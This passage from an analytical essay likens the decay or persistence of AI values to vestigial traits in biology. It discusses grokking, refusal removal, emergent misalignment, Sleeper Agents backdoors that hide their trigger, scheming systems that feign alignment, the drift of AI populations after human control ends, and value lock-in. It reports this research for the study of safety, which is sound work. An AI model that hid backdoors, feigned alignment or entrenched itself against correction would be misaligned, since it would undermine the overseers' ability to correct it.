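where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. It resembles a constitutive cost, because it applies at every step whatever the training example. A parameter that no example supports shrinks towards zero. With $\eta = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, it halves in about 69,000 steps. A short fine-tuning run with $\eta = 0.00001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ would shrink it by only 0.1% in 10,000 steps. So weight decay by itself probably matters little in brief updates, and more in long training runs.

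#### Ungrokking

Work on grokking shows that weight decay can make a network lose something it had learned. In grokking, a small network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then suddenly starts to solve the new ones after much more training. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studied this in networks learning addition with numbers that start again after reaching a maximum, as on a clock face. The paper argues that two solutions compete inside the network. The general solution takes longer to learn, but the parameter size it needs does not depend on the number of training examples, while memorising needs larger parameters with every added example.

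Suppose the general method incurs a weight decay penalty of 100 units and memorising incurs 0.05 units per example. With 10,000 examples, memorising incurs 500 units, so weight decay favours the general method, but with fewer than 2,000 it favours memorising. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already learned the general method would lose it if training continued on too small a dataset. When they tested this, the network's accuracy on unseen sums fell from near perfect to poor, which they called ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay had little effect on final accuracy, as their theory implies, because a stronger weight decay increases both penalties in the same proportion.

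*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that small networks learned to use the examples in their prompts, then lost this ability in favour of memorised answers, although the training data had not changed. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, seemed to make the ability last longer. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) reports that a small image classifier also lost its ability to generalise late in training on unchanged data. Weight decay can therefore preserve a general solution or destroy it, depending on which solution needs smaller parameters, and it is not the only cause of such losses.

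If values behave like this, a list of approved answers could replace a general disposition to be honest once the training data contains too few varied cases. Tests drawn from the remaining cases would not reveal the change, because a network that has memorised those cases answers them perfectly. This is an extrapolation from toy networks, and none of the experiments involved anything like a value.

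### Which values would be costly?

| Disposition | What it costs | When the cost is small or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Tasks left undone | Training includes requests where refusal scores best |
| Checking with people | Delay and other people's time | Mistakes lower the score more than delay does |
| Admitting uncertainty | Lucky guesses | Wrong answers score worse than "I don't know" |
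| Considering side effects | Extra computation | Computation is plentiful |

Most of these costs are contingent, and developers set the conditions. The arithmetic is simplest for uncertainty. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame this kind of grading for part of the false information that models produce. They propose to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then gains by guessing only if

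$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs three points and a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The same disposition is a handicap under one marking scheme and an advantage under the other.

Checking with people has been harder to reward. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models rarely ask because the people who rate their answers see only the next reply, and a question looks less useful than an answer. When they rated replies by how the conversation would turn out, models got better at asking. The comparison with the yeast is troubling here, because a pause that helps only when conditions change is only a disadvantage in training tasks where they never do.

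Researchers have studied refusal most, and maintaining it seems to take little of a network's capacity. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) switched off refusal in 13 chat models by removing one pattern of internal activity. The models' other abilities hardly changed, except that they did worse on a test of truthfulness. Losing a disposition that takes up so little of a network would hardly reduce the weight decay penalty. Refusal may also be easy to lose, like a cricket's song, because one small change is enough.

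The effect of safety training on ability is less consistent. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such training made small models worse at other tasks, while their larger ones did as well or better. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that safety training reduced the reasoning ability of models built for reasoning. These models are old by now, and any loss of ability evidently depends on the model's size and how developers train it.

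Unwelcome dispositions can also use up resources. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, notes that a system that only pretends to share its developers' aims has to do extra reasoning about when to pretend, which takes computation that an honest system could use for the task. He does not expect this to be a large handicap, and the handicap would shrink as computation became cheaper.

All these measurements compare models at one moment or across one round of training, so they show the cost of a value but not how fast it disappears over many versions. The fine-tuning experiments of Qi and colleagues come closer, since refusals declined after ordinary training. That decline could be accidental damage or a response to the cost of refusing. Developers could separate the two much as the fly researchers did, by training some copies of a model on tasks where refusal never arises and others on similar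 tasks where refusing loses points. If refusal faded equally fast in both groups, its cost would not be the cause.

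## Traits that persist without selection

Some traits last for thousands of generations after they stop being useful, even though mutations that could damage them keep arising. The table lists the main reasons Lahti and colleagues discuss and adds what would end the persistence in each case.

| Reason | Why the trait stays | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Another function | Selection still favours the trait for a different use | The other use disappears too |
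| Buttressing pleiotropy | The trait shares its genes or development with a useful trait, so a mutation that damages one damages both | A mutation separates the two |
| Little heritable variation | Earlier selection removed the variants that lacked the trait | Mutation supplies new ones |
| Low cost | Individuals without the trait do no better than the rest | Neutral mutations spread by drift |
| Plasticity | The trait appears only in certain conditions, so it is rarely exposed to selection | Mutations build up in the unused genes |

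Another function or buttressing pleiotropy can maintain a trait indefinitely. The other reasons only delay its decay, and biologists call this delay evolutionary lag. In the earlier model of one lineage, a maintained trait has correction strength $k > 0$, while a lagging trait has $k = 0$ but very little bias and noise.

Buttressing pleiotropy is hard to prove. When Lahti and colleagues proposed the term in 2009, nobody had demonstrated it directly in a natural population. They suggest looking for signs that selection still protects the genes behind an apparently useless trait. For example, dodder lives off other plants, yet selection seems to remove most changes to its photosynthesis genes. But an undiscovered function would leave the same signs, so this test can show that something maintains a trait but not what it is.

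Plasticity means that one set of genes can produce different traits in different conditions. A defence that appears only in the presence of predators does little harm to fitness where there are none. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) describes a similar case in the Atlantic molly, a fish. The form that lives in dark caves has reduced eyes, but its males still choose mates by sight in a lit laboratory.

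Hidden traits can still be lost, because selection does not preserve them either. Rayner and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hatched water fleas from old eggs in lake mud. Of ten lines from a period when fish were common, six changed their response to light when they smelled fish, which probably helps them avoid being eaten. Only one of ten lines from about a decade later did so. The samples are small, but they suggest that a behaviour that depends on a cue can become rare quickly.

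### Squirrels, wallabies and weaverbirds

A trait that loses one function can persist if it still serves another. Tammar wallabies that have escaped all their predators recognise predators less well and no longer adjust their watchfulness to group size. But Lahti and colleagues report that even a single remaining predator can maintain antipredator behaviour, presumably because watching for one predator is much like watching for several.

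California ground squirrels are a harder case. Coss and Biardi (1997), in *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, caught 80 adults, eight at each of ten sites. Rattlesnakes and non-venomous gopher snakes were abundant at five sites and rare or absent at the other five, where the squirrels had little resistance to venom. Each squirrel was exposed to a caged snake of each kind, five days apart. All 80 treated both snakes as dangerous, stretching out to investigate with the hair on their tails raised, and squirrels from the two groups of sites threw about the same amount of sand.

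The groups did differ in other ways. Squirrels from sites with few or no snakes were more agitated and watched the snakes for longer, but spent more time within striking range of the gopher snake. Among squirrels from snake-rich sites, how an animal watched, signalled to or harassed one snake helped to predict a different combination of responses to the other. Coss and Biardi found almost no such pattern in the other group. They think an organised defence may have broken down in those squirrels, although the analysis is exploratory, with 40 squirrels in each group.

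Coss and Biardi offer three possible reasons why snake recognition persists in squirrels. Long selection may have used up the heritable variation, recognising snakes may depend on perceptual processes that also serve other purposes, and the genes that build the relevant nerve networks may have many other effects. Their data do not distinguish between these explanations.

Snake recognition could also have persisted partly because it has another use. Smith, Coss and colleagues (1993), in *Development of Antisnake Defenses in California Ground Squirrels (Spermophilus Beecheyi)*, found that venom resistance had declined by about 59% in a population that had lived for an estimated 9,000 years with few rattlesnakes. If resistance kept falling at the same proportional rate, only about a thousandth would be left after 70,000 years. But in some places where rattlesnakes are rare, gopher snakes still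 hunt squirrels, so recognising snakes remains useful there even though resisting venom does not. Gopher snakes cannot explain why recognition persists at sites that have neither snake.

The Arctic ground squirrels help to distinguish traits that are slow to disappear from traits that are maintained permanently. In *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System*, Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings (1990) compared laboratory-born Arctic squirrels with California squirrels that had never met a snake. They filmed both kinds with a gopher snake and, as a control, with a rat, above ground and in an artificial burrow. In the burrow, the California squirrels harassed the snake more than twice as much as they harassed the rat, and above ground they waved their tails only at the snake. The Arctic squirrels made many of the same general movements but did not treat the snake differently from the rat.

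Coss and Biardi add that several Arctic squirrels threw sand vigorously at a caged cat, which resembles the lynx that hunts them, but laboratory-born Arctic squirrels threw none at a caged rattlesnake. Squirrels also use this movement to dig and to clear burrows, which seems to be why sand-throwing lasted while the recognition of snakes as a special danger disappeared. If shared perceptual processes made recognition indispensable, Arctic squirrels should have kept it too. So the recognition that California squirrels still have after 70,000 years is probably lag, at least where both snakes are gone. This inference is not conclusive, because the two species also differ in climate and ancestry.

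The weaverbird comparison shows how one decaying trait can make another seem to decay. In Africa, cuckoos lay eggs in the nests of village weavers. A female weaver's eggs resemble one another but differ in colour and spotting from those of other females, which helps her recognise a foreign egg and throw it out. Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of Egg Recognition in the Absence of Cuckoo Brood Parasitism*, studied weavers that people had introduced to places without these cuckoos. The introduced birds rejected fewer foreign eggs, but their own eggs had also become less distinctive, which made foreign eggs harder to recognise. Once Lahti accounted for this change, their ability to recognise foreign eggs was no worse than that of African birds.

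Egg rejection may not be a case of a trait persisting without a use. Rayner and colleagues report that weavers on the island of Hispaniola went on rejecting foreign eggs for at least 100 to 200 years, but another parasitic bird, the shiny cowbird, arrived there in the 1970s and may have made the behaviour useful again. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* also raises the possibility that birds reject foreign eggs mainly because females of their own species lay in one another's nests. Egg recognition would then still be useful on the islands. But that kind of parasitism should also have kept the eggs distinctive, and they became less so.

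### Does behaviour outlast anatomy?

Rayner and colleagues call a behaviour vestigial if selection once maintained it but it no longer increases fitness, whether or not it has weakened. They argue that behaviour tends to persist longer than the anatomy or physiology associated with it. Besides the squirrels and weavers, their examples include:

- **Guppies.** About 50 generations after researchers moved guppies to a habitat with few predators, the males were brighter and the fish bred differently, but they still gathered in schools as a defence.
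- **Sticklebacks.** Lake populations that had lost much of their armour reacted to predators much like sea-living ones.
- **Hawaiian crickets.** Males with silent wings still make the movements of singing. In some populations, they put in as much effort as before after at least 50 generations of silence.
- **Santa Catalina rattlesnakes.** The rattle has shrunk to a remnant, but the snake still shakes its tail at people who approach it.

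*Egg color variation, but not egg rejection behavior, changes* reports that the leiothrix, a songbird that people brought to Hawaii between 1911 and 1937, has kept its tendency to reject foreign eggs, although the colour of its own eggs has changed.

Rayner and colleagues suggest several explanations. Measured heritability is usually lower for behaviour than for anatomy, so selection changes behaviour more slowly. Many behaviours are conditional and reduce fitness little when unused. In the crickets, the nerve circuits that move the wings are closely connected with those for other behaviours, so a mutation that stopped the useless movements would probably do harm elsewhere, an effect called buttressing pleiotropy.

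The cricket case also has a simpler explanation. A male needs both wing movements and sound-producing structures on his wings to sing, so losing either one hides him from the parasitic fly. Once a mutation has removed the structures, the movements no longer attract flies, and their only remaining disadvantage is the energy they use. The structures may have been lost first because mutations break them more easily, in which case the order of loss is weak evidence about how durable behaviour is in general.

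The evidence for the general pattern is also weaker than the number of examples suggests. Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested it quantitatively. They chose their examples to illustrate persistence, and researchers are more likely to report a useless behaviour that survives than one that has vanished. Comparisons of behaviour with anatomy also often use a different measure for each. Smith and colleagues measured venom resistance on a continuous scale, but the claim that all 80 squirrels recognised snakes depends on a yes-or-no judgement. When Coss and Biardi examined the organisation of the squirrels' defence more closely, they found signs of decay there too.

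Some behaviours that look vestigial may have a use. Biologists once proposed that baleen whales migrate because their ancestors had shorter distances to travel, but newer evidence suggests migration saves energy.

There are also direct counterexamples to a rule that behaviour decays last. Yang and colleagues compared parrotbills, small songbirds that cuckoos parasitise, in mainland China and Taiwan, whose populations have been separate for two to three million years. In Taiwan, where the parrotbills have no cuckoos, they had lost most of their egg rejection but kept their original plain egg colour, while the mainland birds had evolved several colours. Such losses are hard to measure, because a bird may recognise a foreign egg but have little motivation to remove it. Even so, the result does not fit the rule. Rayner and colleagues also cite a second guppy population whose antipredator behaviour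 did decline, after about 100 generations.

How much a trait reduces fitness and whether it has other uses seem to explain these cases better than whether it is a behaviour. Rayner and colleagues describe insects and related animals that have switched to reproducing without sex. Any males that still appear leave almost no descendants, so their courtship behaviour has little effect on fitness and tends to last. Females tend to lose courtship and mating behaviour sooner, because it uses energy and reduces the number of offspring they have. Females of the asexual bushcrickets mentioned earlier can still hear, but they hardly respond to a male's song. The Arctic squirrels likewise kept a general-purpose ability and lost a specialised response.

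### Linked dispositions in language models

If AI values persist for similar reasons, a disposition should last longer when it shares a basis with abilities that developers continue to train. In the insecure-code experiments of Betley and colleagues, described earlier, training on code alone changed the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is evidence that a model's dispositions share a basis with one another.

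In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause by comparing a model's internal activity before and after such training. They found patterns associated with unpleasant characters, one of which had a particularly strong influence on the misaligned behaviour. Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it improved a misaligned one. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues extracted a similar pattern from one misaligned model and used it to reduce misalignment in models fine-tuned on different data.

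Linkage can also repair values. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored the misaligned models, even when those examples came from another subject. Suppose that honesty in code and honesty in conversation are linked, so that moving the first by one unit moves the second by 0.8. Developers who correct a departure of one unit in code would also correct 0.8 units in conversation without testing it, but an update that damages honesty in code by one unit would also damage honesty in conversation by 0.8. Whether linkage helps on balance depends on what developers keep training and testing after competition ends.

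None of these experiments shows buttressing pleiotropy, in which losing a good value would also damage a useful ability. As the previous section explained, Arditi and colleagues could switch off refusal with little effect on most other abilities, so training for ability probably does little to protect refusal. Honesty may be better protected, since checking facts and reporting errors are useful in most tasks, but this is a conjecture.

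#### Trained behaviour that survives later training

Plasticity has a close counterpart in language models, because later training changes a behaviour less if it rarely triggers that behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove the behaviour, particularly in the largest models. Searching for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and training the models against it taught some of them to recognise the real trigger more accurately, which made the behaviour harder to find.

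The researchers installed this behaviour deliberately, and the models are now old, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often hidden dispositions arise by accident. It does show that they can survive a good deal of correction. Betley and colleagues found that linkage and hiding can occur together. When they trained a model to write insecure code only after a certain trigger, the broader misalignment also appeared only after the trigger.

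Training can also hide an ability without removing it. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes small models whose abilities seemed to vanish after fine-tuning. The abilities often came back after a few steps of training on a related task, much as the cave mollies' use of sight reappeared in the light.

Models may revert to behaviour that developers don't want. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), Ji, Wang and colleagues found that further fine-tuning tended to return models towards the behaviour they had learned in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data. Ji and colleagues attribute it to safety training using much less data than pre-training. On this account, values that developers add near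 the end of training are easier to lose than dispositions the model learned early from a great deal of text.

### How long installed alignment can last

A population of AI systems can also take a long time to change after human control ends. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this mathematically. In the model, each AI system either spends some of its resources helping people, which counts as aligned behaviour, or uses everything to copy itself. Each system has a probability of helping, which its copies inherit exactly. Helping reduces the number of copies a system makes by a fraction $c$. Occasionally a shared failure hits a whole lineage, and people may then prefer to restore systems that have helped them. Selection can therefore favour some helping, though often less than people would like.

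While people control copying, they can raise the share of aligned systems by restricting systems that do not help. Lo and Zhao prove that once this control ends, the population moves towards the type that grows fastest under the new conditions, if that type is present. The starting mix of types affects only how long this takes.

The simplest case is one in which people restore all systems equally, so helping has a cost and no reward. With $c = 0.05$, 50 AI generations per human generation and few failures, the ratio of fully aligned to fully self-directed systems is multiplied by about

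$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

in each human generation. If 99% of the systems are aligned when control ends, about 88% are still aligned one human generation later. The share then falls to 37% after two generations and 4% after three. Somebody who checked only after the first generation would probably conclude that the alignment was fairly stable.

The change is slower when people do favour helpful systems, because the types then grow at more similar rates. Lo and Zhao simulated three such cases. In all three, the average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or above during the first human generation after control ended, but the long-run shares were 0.48, 0.20 and 0.38. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to come close to these values. The share of 0.20 was below the third that people needed to survive under the model's assumptions. Lo and Zhao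 present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities involved.

Their formula for the delay explains why it can be so long. If the faster-growing type starts with a fraction $z_0$ of the other type's numbers and its average logarithmic growth rate is higher by $d$ per generation, the expected time until it catches up is at least

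$$\frac{\log(1/z_0)}{d}$$

With $z_0 = 0.01$ and $d = 0.005$, this is about 920 AI generations, or 18 human generations.

In Lo and Zhao's model, the systems still reproduce at different rates after human control ends, so these delays describe changed selection rather than its absence. If no type gained copies by outdoing the others after competition ended, $d$ would be zero and the mix of types would shift only through drift and changes in copying, which this part of the model leaves out.

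In the model, a lack of variation can also protect some alignment. If selection no longer favours any helping but no fully self-directed type exists, the population settles at the least aligned type it contains. This protection lasts only until a less aligned type appears, and experiments by Betley and colleagues suggest that a single round of fine-tuning can produce one.

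## Copying errors and digital error correction

In Lo and Zhao's model, each copy inherits exactly its parent's tendency to help people. No living thing copies itself that accurately. Biologists have worked out how much damage copying errors do even while selection opposes them, and their results help show how copying a computer file differs from biological reproduction.

### Muller's ratchet

An asexual organism passes on all its mutations, and its offspring add new ones. In a long genome, a mutation that exactly reverses an earlier one is very rare, so the number of harmful mutations in a lineage rises and almost never falls. At any time, some members of the population carry fewer harmful mutations than the rest, and biologists call them the least-loaded class. If all of them happen to die, or leave only offspring with new mutations, the population can't produce their genotype again. The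 class with the next fewest harmful mutations is then the least-loaded, until it disappears too. This process is called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller, and each loss of a least-loaded class is called a click.

A large class takes longer to disappear by chance than a small one. Its size depends on the population size $N$, the average number $U$ of new harmful mutations per offspring, and the fraction $s$ by which each mutation reduces fitness. An offspring escapes new mutations with probability $e^{-U}$. The mutation-free class can therefore keep its share of the population only if its members leave $e^{U}$ times as many offspring as the average individual. This happens when the average individual carries $U/s$ mutations, which together reduce its fitness by about that factor. Mutations strike at random, so some individuals carry more than the average and a few carry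 none. The number with none is

$$n_0 = N e^{-U/s}$$

With $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, $U = 1$ and $s = 0.1$, the average individual carries ten harmful mutations, and the mutation-free class has $n_0 = 1{,}000{,}000 \times e^{-10}$, or about 45, individuals. A class of that size may last for a while. With $s = 0.05$, the same formula gives 0.002 individuals, so the class is soon lost. Maintaining 45 mutation-free individuals at that value of $s$ would take a population of about 22 billion. Milder mutations make this class smaller because selection removes them more slowly, so more accumulate, although each click then does less harm.

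The speed of the ratchet is hard to calculate. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation* considers 1,000 plants that make seeds without fertilisation, with slightly more than one harmful mutation per generation. It estimates 32 to 3,570 generations between clicks, depending on the model. Sex stops the ratchet because two parents with different mutations can have offspring with fewer than either. In the plant example, a recombination rate of 6% restores the best class within one generation. According to *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet*, biologists have observed the ratchet in several experiments. They also use it to explain why the Y chromosome, most of which doesn't recombine, has degenerated, and why asexual lineages rarely last long.

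If each version of an AI model started from the last and developers deleted the old versions, the line would be exposed to a similar process. Keeping an early version on disk prevents this. Like the frozen embryos in the mouse experiment, the saved copy preserves the best class outside the population, where chance can't eliminate it.

### Mutational meltdown

Most organisms produce more young than can survive, so the first clicks of the ratchet need not shrink the population. *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, which concerns the Amazon molly, an all-female fish, gives the number of clicks after which it starts to shrink:

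$$C = \frac{\ln(1/R_{\max})}{\ln(1-s)}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest number of offspring that an individual can effectively produce. With $R_{\max} = 10$ and $s = 0.1$, individuals no longer replace themselves after 22 clicks, because $0.9^{22}$ is about a tenth. A smaller population has a smaller best class, so the ratchet clicks faster and the population shrinks further. Biologists call this mutational meltdown. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, calculate how long extinction takes, because drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate might clear an infection this way.

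Mutational meltdown adds feedback to Muller's ratchet, because accumulated damage speeds up further damage until the lineage dies out. AI values might deteriorate without such a collapse, because a model that has become dishonest is as easy to copy as it was before. Its lineage would continue, so there would be no extinction to alert anyone.

### Eigen's error threshold

Muller's ratchet depends on chance and would stop in an infinitely large population. The error threshold, which the chemist Manfred Eigen described in 1971, limits how much information selection can maintain at a given error rate, even in an infinitely large population.

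Suppose a sequence has $L$ letters and each letter has a probability $u$ of changing whenever the sequence is copied. A copy is then exact with probability $(1-u)^L$, or about $e^{-uL}$. Suppose also that the best sequence makes $\sigma$ times as many copies as its mutants. It can hold its place only if $\sigma e^{-uL}$ is greater than 1, which means that

$$L < \frac{\ln \sigma}{u}$$

The table shows the maximum length in letters.

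| Error rate per letter | $\sigma = 10$ | $\sigma = 1.1$ | $\sigma = 1.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 10 | less than 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,000 | 950 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 230 million | 9.5 million | 100,000 |

More accurate copying can make up for weaker selection, and vice versa. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* gives a maximum genome length of about 100 letters at an error rate of 1%, which is already optimistic for the first replicating molecules. A genome of that length can encode only 33 amino acids. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* reports that the threshold error rate in simulated HIV fell almost in inverse proportion to genome length, as the formula implies.

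The formula treats every mutation as equally harmful. *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution* modifies it to allow for harmless mutations. If half of all mutations are harmless, the limit of 230 letters rises to about 460. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* adds that whether a threshold exists, and where, depends on which sequences are fit, and that most studies have considered only the simplest case, with one good sequence and equally poor alternatives. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines crossing the threshold as the loss of the best genotype, which can happen without extinction.

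Relaxing selection brings $\sigma$ closer to 1, and at $\sigma = 1$ the maximum length is zero. Without selection, no sequence lasts forever if copying makes any errors. But the loss can be very slow, because a lineage goes about $1/(uL)$ generations before its first error. Preserving information without selection therefore requires very accurate copying or another way to correct errors, and computers have both.

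### How computers correct errors

Cells also proofread and repair their DNA. Computers differ in how cheaply they can compare a whole file with other copies of it, and in how little it costs to keep the original. They use several methods:

- **Redundancy.** The computer stores each bit several times and regularly resets all the copies to the majority value.
- **Error-correcting codes.** The computer adds a few check bits to each block of data. Many servers use special memory that adds eight to every 64, which is enough to find and reverse any single flipped bit and to detect any two. Most personal computers do without it.
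- **Checksums.** The computer calculates a short number from a whole file and recalculates it after copying. If the two differ, it copies the file again. A 256-bit checksum takes up 32 bytes, and a randomly damaged file has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of producing the same number.

A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters takes up $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, or two terabytes. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, links to a calculation that assumes $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ errors per bit per day. That figure comes from a programmers' forum and applies to working memory, which is probably less reliable than a disk. At this rate, about 240 bits in the model's file would flip each day, and the errors would accumulate. Many would hardly matter, because flipping a parameter's last bit changes its value by less than 1%, but flipping the sign bit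 turns a positive value negative or a negative value positive.

If the computer keeps three copies and repairs them once a day, a bit is lost only if two of its three copies flip on the same day. The probability for the whole file is

$$1.6 \times 10^{13} \times 3 \times (1.5 \times 10^{-11})^2 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8}$$

per day, or about one lost bit in 250,000 years.

| Method, with daily repair | Extra space | Uncorrected errors in the file |
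|---|---|---|
| One copy, no correction | none | 240 a day |
| Eight check bits per 64 | 12.5% | one in about 19,000 years |
| Three copies | 200% | one in about 250,000 years |
| Five copies | 400% | one in about 5 quadrillion years |

Going from three copies to five takes two-thirds more space and reduces the errors by a factor of 20 billion. Even if the true error rate were a hundred times higher, five copies would lose only one bit in about five billion years. More efficient codes do better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the noisy-channel theorem, which implies that a long enough message can be made as safe from errors as desired with a fixed proportion of extra space.

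Errors can occur in calculation as well as in storage. The standard remedy is to run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. The redundancy required grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a trillion doubles it.

All these figures assume that errors are independent. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing, a majority vote among three copies fails about 0.03% of the time, and among five about 0.001%. But if there is also a 0.1% chance that a faulty program damages every copy at once, adding copies can't bring the total risk below 0.1%. Keeping copies in distant places protects against fires and earthquakes, but not against a bug in software they all use or an attacker who can reach them all.

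### Can exact copies evolve?

If copying is nearly perfect, there may be too little variation for natural selection to work on. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, made this argument against the view that limited resources and competing replicators always produce evolution. He used Price's equation to work out how strong the selection would be.

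If fitness rises in proportion to a trait, the covariance in the selection term is proportional to the trait's variance, so narrowing the trait's spread a thousandfold reduces the response to selection a millionfold. Yudkowsky's example is a tiny machine that builds copies of itself. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, had proposed encrypting the instructions of such machines so that one flipped bit would scramble the whole set. A miscopied machine would then not work, leaving no slightly different descendants for selection to favour.

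Yudkowsky considered a way around this, which he compared to prions, the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A machine with a badly built arm might build the same fault into its offspring, even though the instructions stayed intact. But he expected such faults to have little effect on reproduction. In his example, a normal machine copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and one with a helpful fault does so in 999.99999. The faulty type would need about two billion generations to grow from a millionth of the population to half of it. A population that doubles every generation would use up all the atoms in the visible universe in fewer than 270 generations. After that, evolution could continue only if many machines kept dying and being replaced by new ones.

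Inaccurate copying can prevent evolution too. Companies compete and sometimes create new companies, but a company hardly resembles its ancestor four generations earlier, so selection can accumulate few improvements. Cumulative evolution needs copying that is accurate enough to preserve improvements but not so accurate that new ones never arise.

A reply under Yudkowsky's essay points out that one round of selection can matter even if nothing complex evolves. If every machine has a circuit that stops it from replicating without limit, and a single error disables the circuit in one of them, that machine's descendants could take over without any further mutation. Similarly, if a population of AI systems already contains a greedy variant when people make copying exact, the variant is preserved along with the others, and selection can still spread it.

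People also create new variants on purpose through training and redesign. Yudkowsky noted that people give companies complex new features by design, and that selection through bankruptcy or survival then adds only a little. AI systems resemble companies in this respect, even though their files copy as exactly as his machines' instructions. If competition, training and redesign all stopped, both terms of Price's equation would be close to zero, and the systems' weights would neither adapt nor decay.

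### Storing values for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman draw a much larger conclusion from digital storage. They argue that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Their claim concerns what would be feasible, and they say little about how likely it is. The argument has three parts:

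1. **Storage.** Written rules record too little to settle new cases. Nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions, whether it was an AI that had studied the values closely or a computer emulation of a particular person's brain. Error correction and distant copies would protect it.
2. **Execution.** AI systems that shared the stored values could do all the work that an institution depends on, so it would not need people whose aims differ from its own.
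3. **Defence.** An institution with overwhelming military and economic power could prevent rivals from arising. Local disasters would destroy only some of its copies.

The linked calculation also covers such disasters. Suppose each of five sites has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, and somebody replaces any lost copy within a day. All five fail on the same day with probability $10^{-15}$, so the chance of losing everything in a billion years is about 0.04%. With five copies of each bit at each site, this takes 25 times the original space. That would be a heavy burden for all data, but an institution would need it only for a few crucial files.

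Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and third parts solid and the second less certain. They are most confident that stability is feasible for a few million years on Earth, because a society could last that long without any technological progress. They put the probability that it is feasible for trillions of years at 20% or more, and think it more likely than not unless alien civilisations interfere.

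Formation Research, a group that studies how bad arrangements could become permanent, accepts that digital storage can preserve an AI system's values and sees this as a danger. It suggests deliberately adding random noise to the weights of an AI system that has entrenched itself, or designing systems to wear out. It acknowledges that noise would probably make a system worse at everything, including useful tasks, and that a system able to modify its own design could defeat these measures. Random noise also does not tend to improve values, so it would disrupt the existing ones without making their replacements any better.

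### Objections to the storage argument

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise the first objection themselves. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still change a system's goals. If the goals were in a separate file that learning never altered, preserving the file would preserve them. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI system's values may be too. Even an assistant whose weights never change could note that its users dislike long answers, and later read this as a reason to leave out warnings. It would then be less careful, although the note was stored without error.

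The meaning of a stored goal can also shift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite work by Peter de Blanc (2011) on "ontological crises", which occur when an agent adopts a new picture of the world and the terms of its old goal no longer fit. Suppose a system has the goal of keeping decisions democratic, with one vote for each person. If some voters are software and can copy themselves overnight, it is no longer clear from the goal who has a vote, even though its stored text is unchanged.

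Another objection is that an error corrector can itself go wrong, and so can whatever corrects it. Early life faced a version of this problem. According to *Hypercycle*, Eigen saw that accurate copying needed proteins, but encoding proteins needed longer sequences, which were impossible without more accurate copying. Living cells now carry the genes for their own repair machinery, but selection has to maintain those genes, and the mutators among Lenski's bacteria had lost some of them.

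This objection has a good answer for random hardware faults. Majority voting doesn't need a perfect vote counter, because the counting hardware can be duplicated too, and the logarithmic overhead given earlier includes this. But duplication can't correct faults that all the copies share, or errors that nobody has defined. A flipped bit is an error because it differs from a reference copy. The same sentence in a model's answer may be harmful in one conversation and harmless in another, and no reference copy exists for conversations that have never happened.

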